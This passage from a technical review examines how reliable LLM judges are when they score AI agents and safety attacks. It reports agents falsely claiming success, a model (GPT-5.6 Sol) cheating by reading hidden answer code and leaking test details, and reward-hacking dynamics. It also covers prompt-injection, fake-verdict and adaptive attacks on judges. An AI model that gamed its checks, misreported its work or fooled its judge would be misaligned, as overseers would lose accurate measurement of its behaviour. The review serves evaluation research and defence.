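Advani tested whether judges catch such claims in customer-service runs, where a program could compare the final database with the correct one. In 616 of the 1,730 runs that eight models failed, the agent ended by claiming success, which Advani calls a false success. False successes made up nearly half the failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks allowed it, so other differences between the domains could explain the gap.

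Five judges then had to tell false successes from real ones. If $s$ is the judge's score for how likely a run is to have failed, the measure is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(\text{false success}) > s(\text{real success})\big)$$

with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Judge | Full record | Final message removed | All the agent's words removed | Full record plus the task's correct requirements |
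|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | — |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | — |

All the scores are poor, and hiding the agent's words changed them only slightly, so removing the account wouldn't produce a good judge on these tasks. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct requirements raised its score from 0.58 with the ordinary full record to 0.63. Advani instead compares the 0.63 with 0.64, the score from the test without the final message, and argues that the judges had enough information but failed to use it.

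He attributes the failures to confident language, and some evidence supports this. Among runs that had all failed, three judges gave much higher failure scores when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. But judges showed the same preference when they saw none of the agent's words, so something else in the record must also have influenced them. Perhaps it was that agents that give up tend to make fewer changes. Whatever the cause, training an agent on these scores would reward it for claiming success when it should admit failure.

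Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks, with a best score of 0.54. That result is much weaker evidence because the test contained only failed runs. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the rest, and judges were asked whether it had completed the task. A judge that correctly marked every run as a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

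A simple classifier based on word patterns did much better than the judges on the customer-service runs, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. People reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. The comparison favours the classifier, because Advani trained it, but not the judges, on labelled runs. Its score fell below 0.70 when he trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, making honest admissions of failure sound like confident completions changed about 20% to 25% of verdicts from both the classifiers and the judges.

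## What happens to reported results when judges err under attack?

An agent's report or a stranger's email can mislead a judge into giving a wrong verdict. Researchers combine verdicts into figures such as attack success rates, and use these to decide which attack is strongest or which model is safest. False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel out in such a figure, but they cancel out less when an attack pushes most of the errors in one direction.

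### Four safety judges on disputed responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the output of chatbots under attack. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They sent the requests both unaltered and through four attacks. One attack samples many responses to slightly altered requests, two use a program to search for text that makes the model comply, and one uses a second model to rewrite the request.

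People rated the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted responses rated 3 or higher as harmful. The raters assessed whether the model was trying to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside raters' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

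The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four established safety judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher. The paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and responding model. HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests, but up to 58% of the time on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Smaller models' responses were generally slightly harder to judge. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so changing its decision threshold would not have made it accurate.

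Accuracy also depended on the subject of the request. On the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, average accuracy rose to 70%. The researchers propose these requests as a more reliable benchmark, but they chose them using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so some of the gain could be luck.

Combining the judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the other three judges were all wrong about a response, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

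The paper reports 6,642 labelled responses in most places and 6,442 in one. The first figure is almost certainly correct, since the two groups of labels (2,370 and 4,272) add up to it, as do the harmful and harmless responses (1,437 and 5,205). The paper also describes 78% of the responses as harmful and 22% as harmless, but these percentages appear to be swapped.

### Why near-chance accuracy describes the hard cases

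Most attacks fail, and paying people to read thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. The researchers therefore ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on all the responses first and had people label only those it flagged as harmful. People considered just 22% of the flagged responses harmful.

StrongREJECT had therefore already flagged every response in the test, and most of the harmless ones were probably unusually hard to recognise as harmless. The judges' accuracy was near chance on these disputed responses, but it may be better across everything a model writes under attack.

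A judge can be accurate overall and still do badly on disputed responses. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, made up of 900 plain refusals and 100 disputed responses, 22 of which are harmful. A judge is right about 99% of the refusals and 55% of the disputed responses, whether or not they are harmful. Its overall accuracy is about 95%. But it flags 9 refusals, 35 harmless disputed responses and 12 harmful ones as harmful, so the measured attack success rate is 5.6% when the true rate is 2.2%.

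Because of the filtering, nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT judged harmless, so the study also can't show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed.

### What carries over to agents

All of these labels are for single responses, and the accuracy figures probably don't apply to trajectories. Harmfulness is a matter of degree, and there is little difference between a rating of 2 (an indirect refusal that may give incomplete information) and 3 (partial compliance that may give incomplete instructions). Whether an agent sent money to a particular account is a much clearer question. Cao and colleagues' judges, which checked the records of attacked agents for a known planted task, matched human labels at least 95% of the time.

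The underlying problem still applies to agents. Developers usually check a judge on ordinary output and then use it on output that an attack has changed. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may write a different kind of report, take unusual steps or stop early, and a judge's accuracy on normal runs is weak evidence of its accuracy on these runs. Disputed cases are also common among agents, because near-target attacks are designed to produce outcomes that closely resemble the correct one.

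When a program can check the final state, as in AgentDojo, researchers can score attacks without a judge. They still need one when success depends on what the agent wrote or on whether it had the user's permission.

### How errors accumulate over many attempts

Attackers can try more than once, so many studies count an attack as successful if it works at least once in several attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed how much this choice affects the results. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

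$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

For example, one study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Its own attack had 392 responses per request, any one of which could count as a success, while the rival had only one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one of the 50 counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of that attack's apparent strength may therefore have come from repetition.

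False rejections accumulate in the same way. In these tests, a judge makes a false rejection when it calls a harmless response harmful, and the study records a successful attack. If a judge does this independently 1% of the time, and a model gives 100 harmless responses to a request, the chance of at least one apparent success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A perfectly safe model would therefore appear to fail on 63% of requests. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one in 2,000 harmless responses. The repeated-sampling attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so staying below 5% there would require an error rate of about one in 195,000.

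This may explain why, in the comparison the paper highlights, the repeated-sampling attack had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false rejections.

The 63% figure assumes independent errors. If the judge always errs on the same 1% of requests and never on others, the false success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Real errors probably fall between these extremes. When an attack changes its wording each time, the judge has to score more varied responses and has more chances to make a new mistake.

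The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring a success. This helps when some of the flags are likely to be correct. But if the judge wrongly flags 1% of a safe model's 10,000 harmless responses, all of the roughly 100 flags will be false, and someone will have to read the flagged responses to find that out.

A very low reported attack success rate is more informative, because it limits how many responses the judge could have wrongly flagged. In Gong and colleagues' language tasks, which an LLM scored, attacks with unrelated targets succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.4% of cases over three attempts. If errors were independent, the judge could have wrongly flagged at most about 0.13% of those responses. It could still have made more errors on near targets, which are harder to score.

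### Correcting a rate for known errors

If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that truly succeed, $r$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the expected reported rate $o$ mixes correct and incorrect flags:

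$$o = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$p = \frac{o - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose a judge reports that 40% of attacks succeeded, and that it catches 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 20% of failures. The true rate is then

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} \approx 29\%$$

Out of 1,000 attempts, 286 succeeded, and the judge flagged 257 of them. It also flagged 143 of the 714 failures, for a total of 400 flagged attempts.

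With these error rates, the judge overstates the true rate when it is below 67% and understates it when it is higher, because a higher true rate means more successes to miss and fewer failures to flag by mistake.

The judge's error rates are estimates, so the corrected figure needs an interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. If the error rates in the example came from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 36%, even with unlimited test attempts.

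*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the example, 257 of the 400 flags are correct, so the corrected rate is 26%. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the 29 real ones the judge missed. Precision also changes with how often attacks succeed. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem.

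### When the attack changes the error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that $r$ and $f$ are the same in the labelled sample and in the test. Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable when both use the same judge and prompt. An attack can break the assumption even if the judge and prompt stay the same, because it changes the text that the judge reads.

*Know Thy Judge*, a study of common safety judges, found that small changes to a response, such as in its style, could shift a judge's error rate by up to 24 percentage points. The table shows how shifts like this could affect the earlier example. The reported rate is 40% in every row.

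| Effect of the attack on the judge | True successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 29% |
| Harmless responses look harmful | 90% | 35% | 9% |
| Harmful responses look harmless | 66% | 20% | 43% |

A researcher who measured the judge's errors on ordinary responses would report 29% in all three cases. The interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because it covers only the uncertainty from limited samples.

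An agent's false claims can likewise inflate the success rate a judge reports. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, GPT-4o passed 92% of successful runs, 29% of ordinary failed runs, and 56% of failed runs with false claims of progress. Suppose an agent truly succeeds 30% of the time and makes such claims whenever it fails. At those pass rates, GPT-4o would report a success rate of about 67%. Correcting for its ordinary error rates would lower this only to 60%, twice the true rate.

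Comparisons between systems can mislead even when the judge has the same overall accuracy on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The last column of this table gives the reported attack success rate, and the two error columns follow from the published figures.

| System | True successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
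|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System A looks much safer than System B, but the difference comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's way of refusing for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack. In the mobile study, judges' errors moved some entries by up to 13 places in the ranking even though nobody was attacking the judges.

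### When the verdict is a training reward

Reinforcement learning can find a judge's weaknesses even when no one is looking for them. If an agent is rewarded whenever the judge passes its work, training makes whatever behaviour gets more passes more common, whether or not the work deserves to pass.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of its tasks, and the judge passes 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures. The average reward is

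$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.34$$

Now suppose the agent sometimes skips the task and writes a kind of report that the judge accepts half the time. Such reports earn 0.50 on average, so training favours them over honest attempts. If the agent eventually writes only these reports, its average reward rises from 0.34 to 0.50 while its true success rate falls from 30% to zero. A developer who watched only the reward would think the agent was improving.

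The judge's false acceptance rate was only 10% in the developer's tests because they included few or no reports of this kind. An average over ordinary failures is a poor guide to the worst case, and training tends to move the agent towards the worst case. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports one example, in which judges accepted nearly empty answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* studies several attacks, including one that uses a judge's score to guide the search for text that makes a model comply, much as training uses a reward. As the attacks progressed, neither people's harm ratings nor the judges' scores rose consistently. However, the researchers labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded most refusals, so the attacks may have become better at overcoming refusals without this showing in the ratings.

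If a second judge is added to penalise cheating, the model may learn to hide the cheating, as it may when graders read its reasoning. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, suggests instead using detected cheating to find and fix the loophole in the scoring.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A single decision about how to classify runs can also greatly change a headline result. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup.

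METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
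| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR (2026) had said in January that its error bars usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and further for the newest models. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable, and this is why the middle interval is so wide. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

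METR's figures show how much a result can depend on how runs are classified, but they don't measure an LLM judge's error rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, LLMs, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several human reviewers check these runs and decide the final scores. METR describes this as its general procedure and doesn't specify who classified GPT-5.6 Sol's runs.

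Human review of flagged runs removes false alarms but can't recover cheating that was never flagged. In 2025, METR searched one set of runs for cheating using both an LLM monitor and a check for unusually high scores. The monitor found four real cases and the score check found three, with only two in common. Both methods also raised many false alarms. METR called its monitor crude and thought a much better one was feasible, but the test shows how a run that involved cheating could still be counted as a success.

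Even careful reviewers have to decide what counts as cheating. In one task, agents often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as cheating because the agents seemed to be repeating a habit from training, but acknowledged that the label was debatable.

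## What makes a judge more reliable, and how should it be tested?

Each remedy reduces only some kinds of error. Asking for three verdicts instead of one reduces random errors, but a judge that hasn't seen the electricity bill still can't tell whether $84 was the right amount.

| Cause of the error | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The view leaves out the evidence | Let the judge look it up | The judge misreads what it finds, or meets hostile text on the way |
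| Verdicts vary from run to run | Take a majority vote | The judge makes the same mistake every time |
| A web page or email addresses the judge | Keep outside text out of the view | The judge loses evidence, and the agent can copy a planted value into its action |
| The agent gives a false account | Remove the account, or warn the judge | The judge fails more successful runs |
| A value in the action has no basis | Trace each value to its source | The source may be a stranger's email |
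| The judge estimates something code could check | Use code for that part | Someone has to write a correct check for each task |
| The case is too close to call | Pass it to a person | The judge may be confident and wrong |

### Judges that gather evidence

Zhuge and colleagues introduced the agentic judge in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). They compared its verdicts on agents' attempts at a set of AI development tasks with those of an ordinary LLM judge and three human experts. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the set had 55 tasks with 365 requirements. The agentic judge agreed with people about 90% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for ordinary LLM judges. It cost about $31 and took two hours, while the human assessment cost about $1,300 and took 86.5 hours. The study covered only code generation.

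In the November 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues describe an agentic judge's work as a series of checks. If $k_t$ is what the judge knows after $t$ checks, starting with the trajectory, each round has the form

$$\text{check}_t = \text{plan}(k_t), \qquad k_{t+1} = \text{update}(k_t,\ \text{check}_t,\ \text{result}_t)$$

The judge uses what it knows to choose a check, the environment returns a result, and the judge adds that result to what it knows. After the last check, it turns everything it has learned into a verdict. For the electricity bill, the steps might be:

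1. **Plan a check.** The judge works out that there should be exactly one payment of $84 to the electricity company, and decides to look at the bank's transaction list.
2. **Gather evidence.** The list shows one payment of $84.
3. **Update.** The amount and the number of payments are right, but the judge still doesn't know whose account received the money. It looks up last month's payment to the company and finds a different account number.
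4. **Decide.** The judge fails the run, or asks a person whether the company has changed its account.

A developer can also fix the list of checks in advance. But You and colleagues don't count a judge as agentic if it only repeats the same overall assessment and takes a vote, because the repetitions don't gather evidence or test particular claims.

### How much access to the environment helps

*AJ-Bench*, released in April 2026, measures the benefit directly by having the same models judge agents' trajectories with and without tools. It has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. For the web research tasks, judges with tools could browse the web. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to recreate the final state, so that these judges could inspect it.

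With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. The best of the 13 judges without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1. The paper concludes that its judges with tools outperform the best judges without them, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

F1 hides which errors became rarer. The table gives DeepSeek's two error rates, first without tools and then with them.

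| Task | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| Deep web research | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Presentations | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Documents | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

Much of the improvement came from recognising more successes. On deep research tasks, false rejections fell by 32 points while false acceptances rose by 15 points, so the judge still became better at telling failures from successes. Even when it could query the database, it accepted more than half of the failed database runs. A judge like this would be more useful for measuring an agent's success rate than for stopping bad payments.

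By contrast, GPT-5 mini's false acceptances fell on six of the seven kinds of task, but it rejected slightly more successes on two of them. Some of these figures are imprecise because the document tasks provided only 24 trajectories.

DeepSeek's errors rarely came from failing to use a tool. In its standard mode, between 78% and 100% of its errors on each kind of task came from misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly about correct evidence. In one case, an agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, noticed that the instruction could mean moving every copy, and accepted the agent's reading as defensible. The benchmark counts the run as a failure. Many people might agree with the judge, so the error may be due as much to an ambiguous instruction as to bad reasoning.

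In another case, the judge correctly found that a required file didn't exist, but the software recorded a pass. The judge may have run out of tokens before giving its verdict, or the software may have read the wrong part of its output. A developer should treat a missing or unreadable verdict as a failure to judge, never as a pass.

Allowing more rounds of tool use improved DeepSeek's scores, especially when the original limit was low. Increasing reasoning effort helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. Scores also depended on the agent framework. With a different framework, GPT-5 mini's score on broad research fell to 51.1, below the 60.8 it scored without tools.

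Tools help less when there is little to look up. You et al. compared agentic and ordinary judges on fixed pairs of chatbot answers. On one benchmark, RM-Bench, the best agentic judge scored 83.7 and the other four scored between 50 and 67, while three ordinary judges scored between 70 and 74. The judges used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

### The risk of reading more

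A judge that inspects the environment reads more text written by other people. You et al. warn that access to search engines, databases and other tools exposes judges to prompt injection and lets them cause side effects. In the bill case, a judge that opens the email to verify the account number also reads whatever else the sender put there. It loses the protection that Google's critic gets from seeing only metadata.

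A developer can limit the damage by giving the judge read-only tools and by having code return only the fields the judge needs. For example, a tool could return the account number from last month's payment without the description the payee wrote. The judge could then compare account numbers without reading any free text.

Access to evidence doesn't guarantee that a judge will rely on it, either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave agentic judges a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached a particular verdict. The study tested four models on five datasets, including parts of *AJ-Bench*. Each judge assessed every run three times without the note and three times with a note that contradicted its usual verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of initially correct verdicts.

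In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one example, both versions of the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but the version with the note marked the run as a failure. The two open models more often stopped checking too early or invented a reason to agree with the note.

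Brown and colleagues designed the note to measure bias, not to imitate an attacker. It had the largest effect in the judge's instructions or in a final user message, places where outsiders usually can't write, and roughly half that effect in the middle of the trajectory. The finding still matters when one judge or reviewer checks another's work, because the second should reach its own verdict before seeing the first one's.

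The researchers also tested four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, "right to wrong" is the share of correct verdicts that the note reversed, and "wrong to right" is the share of incorrect verdicts that it corrected.

| Remedy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A short guide based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
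| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second check on every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

Suppose the judge, when shown no note, is right about 80 of 100 runs. If it then sees a note contradicting its verdict on every run, about 14 correct verdicts become wrong and 6 wrong ones become correct, leaving 72 correct. With the one-line instruction, 4 correct verdicts become wrong and about 2 wrong ones become correct, leaving 78. The instruction prevents most of the loss, though leaving out the note would prevent all of it. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading text.

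### Combining code with a judge

When code can answer only part of a question, a developer can use an LLM judge for the rest. *HAS-Bench* (2026) calculates what it can from the environment's state and uses LLM judges only to assess the quality of an interaction or an outcome expressed in words. It also describes a planned audit in which two people independently label a sample of the judged items and a third resolves disagreements.

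*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) narrows the judge's task further. Code first extracts one field from the run, such as the text of emails to a particular person. The judge then answers a yes-or-no question about that field alone, and the majority of three answers becomes the verdict. Hostile text elsewhere in the run never reaches the judge, but the judge also can't detect when the code has extracted the wrong field.

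Other benchmarks combine a judge with exact checks. *LivePI* (2026) gives its judge the full record and the results of exact checks, so that the judge can compare an agent's claims with those results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which code checked whether the agent performed the harmful action and a judge checked whether its reply concealed this. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both tests.

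These are scoring designs and don't measure how much the combination helps. *OpenComputer*, by Wei and colleagues, provides some evidence of a gain. Its code checks agreed with people more often after disagreements with an LLM evaluator had helped expose bugs in the checks.

How the developer combines the two results determines which error becomes rarer. Suppose a code check accepts 5% of bad runs and rejects 2% of good ones, while a judge accepts 15% of bad runs and rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent and a run must pass both, they accept

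$$0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.75\%$$

of bad runs but reject

$$1 - (0.98 \times 0.90) = 11.8\%$$

of good ones. If passing either test is enough, they reject only 0.2% of good runs but accept about 19% of bad ones. Requiring both makes more sense for payments. Real errors may overlap, for instance when the code and the judge both trust the same false confirmation, and the benefit is then smaller.

### Letting the judge abstain

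A developer can also use the judge only for clear cases by setting two score thresholds. Software rejects runs that score below the lower threshold, passes runs that score above the upper one and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, asked how much work a judge could take over this way without exceeding a set error rate. For automatic rejections, they looked for the highest threshold $\theta$ at which

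$$\Pr(\text{run succeeded} \mid \text{score} \le \theta) \le 0.10$$

with about 95% confidence. A small model they had trained as a judge could take over 58.5% of verdicts on Lù and colleagues' web runs and 29.7% on a set of tool-use conversations. On separate test tasks, fewer than 4% of its automatic rejections were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol could take over 70.4% of verdicts on the web runs but none on the conversations.

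The guarantee mostly covers rejections. Gan and colleagues could rarely certify automatic passes at a useful error rate, so people would still have to review the runs that looked successful, including any the judge wrongly accepted. Automatic rejection saves reviewers a lot of time on a benchmark where most runs fail, but it helps much less with a goal check, where most actions are fine and the serious mistake is approving a bad one.

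The amount of work saved also depends heavily on how often agents succeed. In one of the other web collections, only 16% of runs succeeded, so a program that rejected every run without reading it would meet a 20% error limit.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives a verdict if it is confident and searches the web for evidence if it isn't. If it is still unsure, it abstains and passes the case to a person. The method applies to factual question answering, so its results may not carry over to agent trajectories.

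All of these systems need a useful measure of confidence. A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Developers can use labelled examples to adjust badly calibrated scores. If verdicts given with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, software can change the stated confidence to 70%.

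Recalibrating a judge's scores makes them match actual success rates more closely, but doesn't help the judge tell good runs from bad ones, which requires better evidence or better training. If a judge gives a failed run 0.9 and a successful run 0.8, any adjustment that keeps scores in the same order still ranks the failed run higher. Gan and colleagues show that such adjustments don't change how much work their method can automate.

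Abstention also fails when the judge is confidently wrong, as Mohammadi's step-checking judge was about one of the invented promises. Such a case would probably not be sent to a human reviewer because the judge's confidence was high. An attacker could try to cause the same kind of confident error, so developers need to measure confidence on altered runs as well as ordinary ones.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, as Anthropic's study of approval prompts showed. Sending them a few doubtful cases with the relevant evidence should work better than asking them to approve everything, but a developer would need to test this.

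### What to include in a test

A test should start with matched clean and faulty runs, so that the tester can report the rates of both false alarms and missed faults. The faults should include some that leave the final reply unchanged, as well as small errors such as a payment of $94 instead of $84. Since planted faults can be easier to catch than natural ones, the test also needs some real failures labelled by people.

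*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act, used paired tasks to check its judge. The judge disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 4 of 200 responses. In all four, it classified the agent as having declined to act, while most annotators thought it hadn't. Reporting the direction of the errors is useful because it shows that the judge would make agents look slightly more cautious than they are.

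Some researchers set a minimum standard before they use a judge. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 and allowed no more than 15% of the judge's accusations of lying to be wrong. Candidates had to meet both limits on two sets of 30 items, and only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did. People labelled the second set after the researchers had finalized the prompt, so nobody could tune the prompt to those labels. The 15% limit covers only false accusations, so a separate limit on missed lies would make the standard stricter.

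The judge should read every version of a run several times. If its verdicts on identical text differ 5% of the time, an alteration with no effect will still appear to reverse about 5% of single verdicts. Brown and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing majority verdicts. However, judging 100 runs ten times still gives a sample of only 100 runs.

The next step is to alter what each party can write. Khalifa and colleagues found that F1 on unaltered records was a poor guide to how judges handled altered ones, so ordinary accuracy can't replace this part of the test. For a correct payment of the electricity bill, the changes might include:

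| Who writes the text | What the tester changes | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or an earlier reviewer | Adds a mistaken verdict on the run | Still a pass |
| The user | Claims permission to break a rule that the judge enforces, and the agent does so | Becomes a fail |
| A third party | Adds text to a web page that argues for rejection | Still a pass |
| A third party | Forges a bill, which the agent then pays | Becomes a fail |
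| The payment service | Returns a confirmation although no money moved | Becomes a fail |
| The agent | Claims an extra check that it never made | The payment is still right, but the report is false |
| The agent | Pays $94 but reports $84 | Becomes a fail |

The tester should make similar changes to already faulty runs, to find out whether the text can turn a fail into a pass. The last column also shows which verdicts the judge could reach from what it sees. If a forged bill and a real one look the same to the judge, it needs another source of evidence, such as previous payments.

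### Attackers who adapt

Testing a judge against a fixed set of attacks shows how well it resists those attacks, but an attacker who can see the result of each attempt may find one that works better. The best evidence for how much this matters comes from tests of agents rather than judges.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in 21 scenarios. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the defender's answers and feedback from the scoring program. The defender started afresh each time. Over 945 contests, the results were:

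| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of success rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Either way, a test that stopped after one attempt would have made all three models look almost immune. The success rate was still rising at round 15.

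Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see the contest's history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history never succeeded.

Successful attack sequences worked again in 67% of trials when the researchers replayed them on the same model, but in only 12% when they used a different model. A developer who tests a new judge with attacks collected against an older one could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

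The defenders had no tools, and most scenarios involved secrets or planted instructions, so these percentages don't estimate a judge's error rate. But a few scenarios resemble judging. In one, the model decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker tries to get it accepted by faking authority. In a larger repeat of this scenario, attackers succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1 of 60 against GPT-5.4 and none of 60 against Claude Opus 4.6. In a related test of the same scenario, adding a paragraph that told models to trust the original task over later contradictions cut successes from 13 of 45 to none. The same paragraph had no effect in a scenario about keeping a password secret, where attackers succeeded 18 of 45 times with or without it.

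A tester could adapt this method to a judge by letting the attacker revise one part of the input, such as an email, after each verdict. The attacker should get the same feedback a real one could get. Someone who can run the same product on their own account may see every veto, while someone who can only send emails may learn only whether a payment arrived. The tester should report the attack's success rate after each round, and test any fix against new attacks as well as the ones that prompted it.

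### How many runs are enough

A judge that makes no errors in a test can still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To show that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough error-free runs to make that chance small:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A one-sided 95% limit uses $\alpha = 0.05$. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval uses $\alpha = 0.025$, which is stricter.

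| Error rate to rule out | Error-free runs, one-sided limit | Error-free runs, two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

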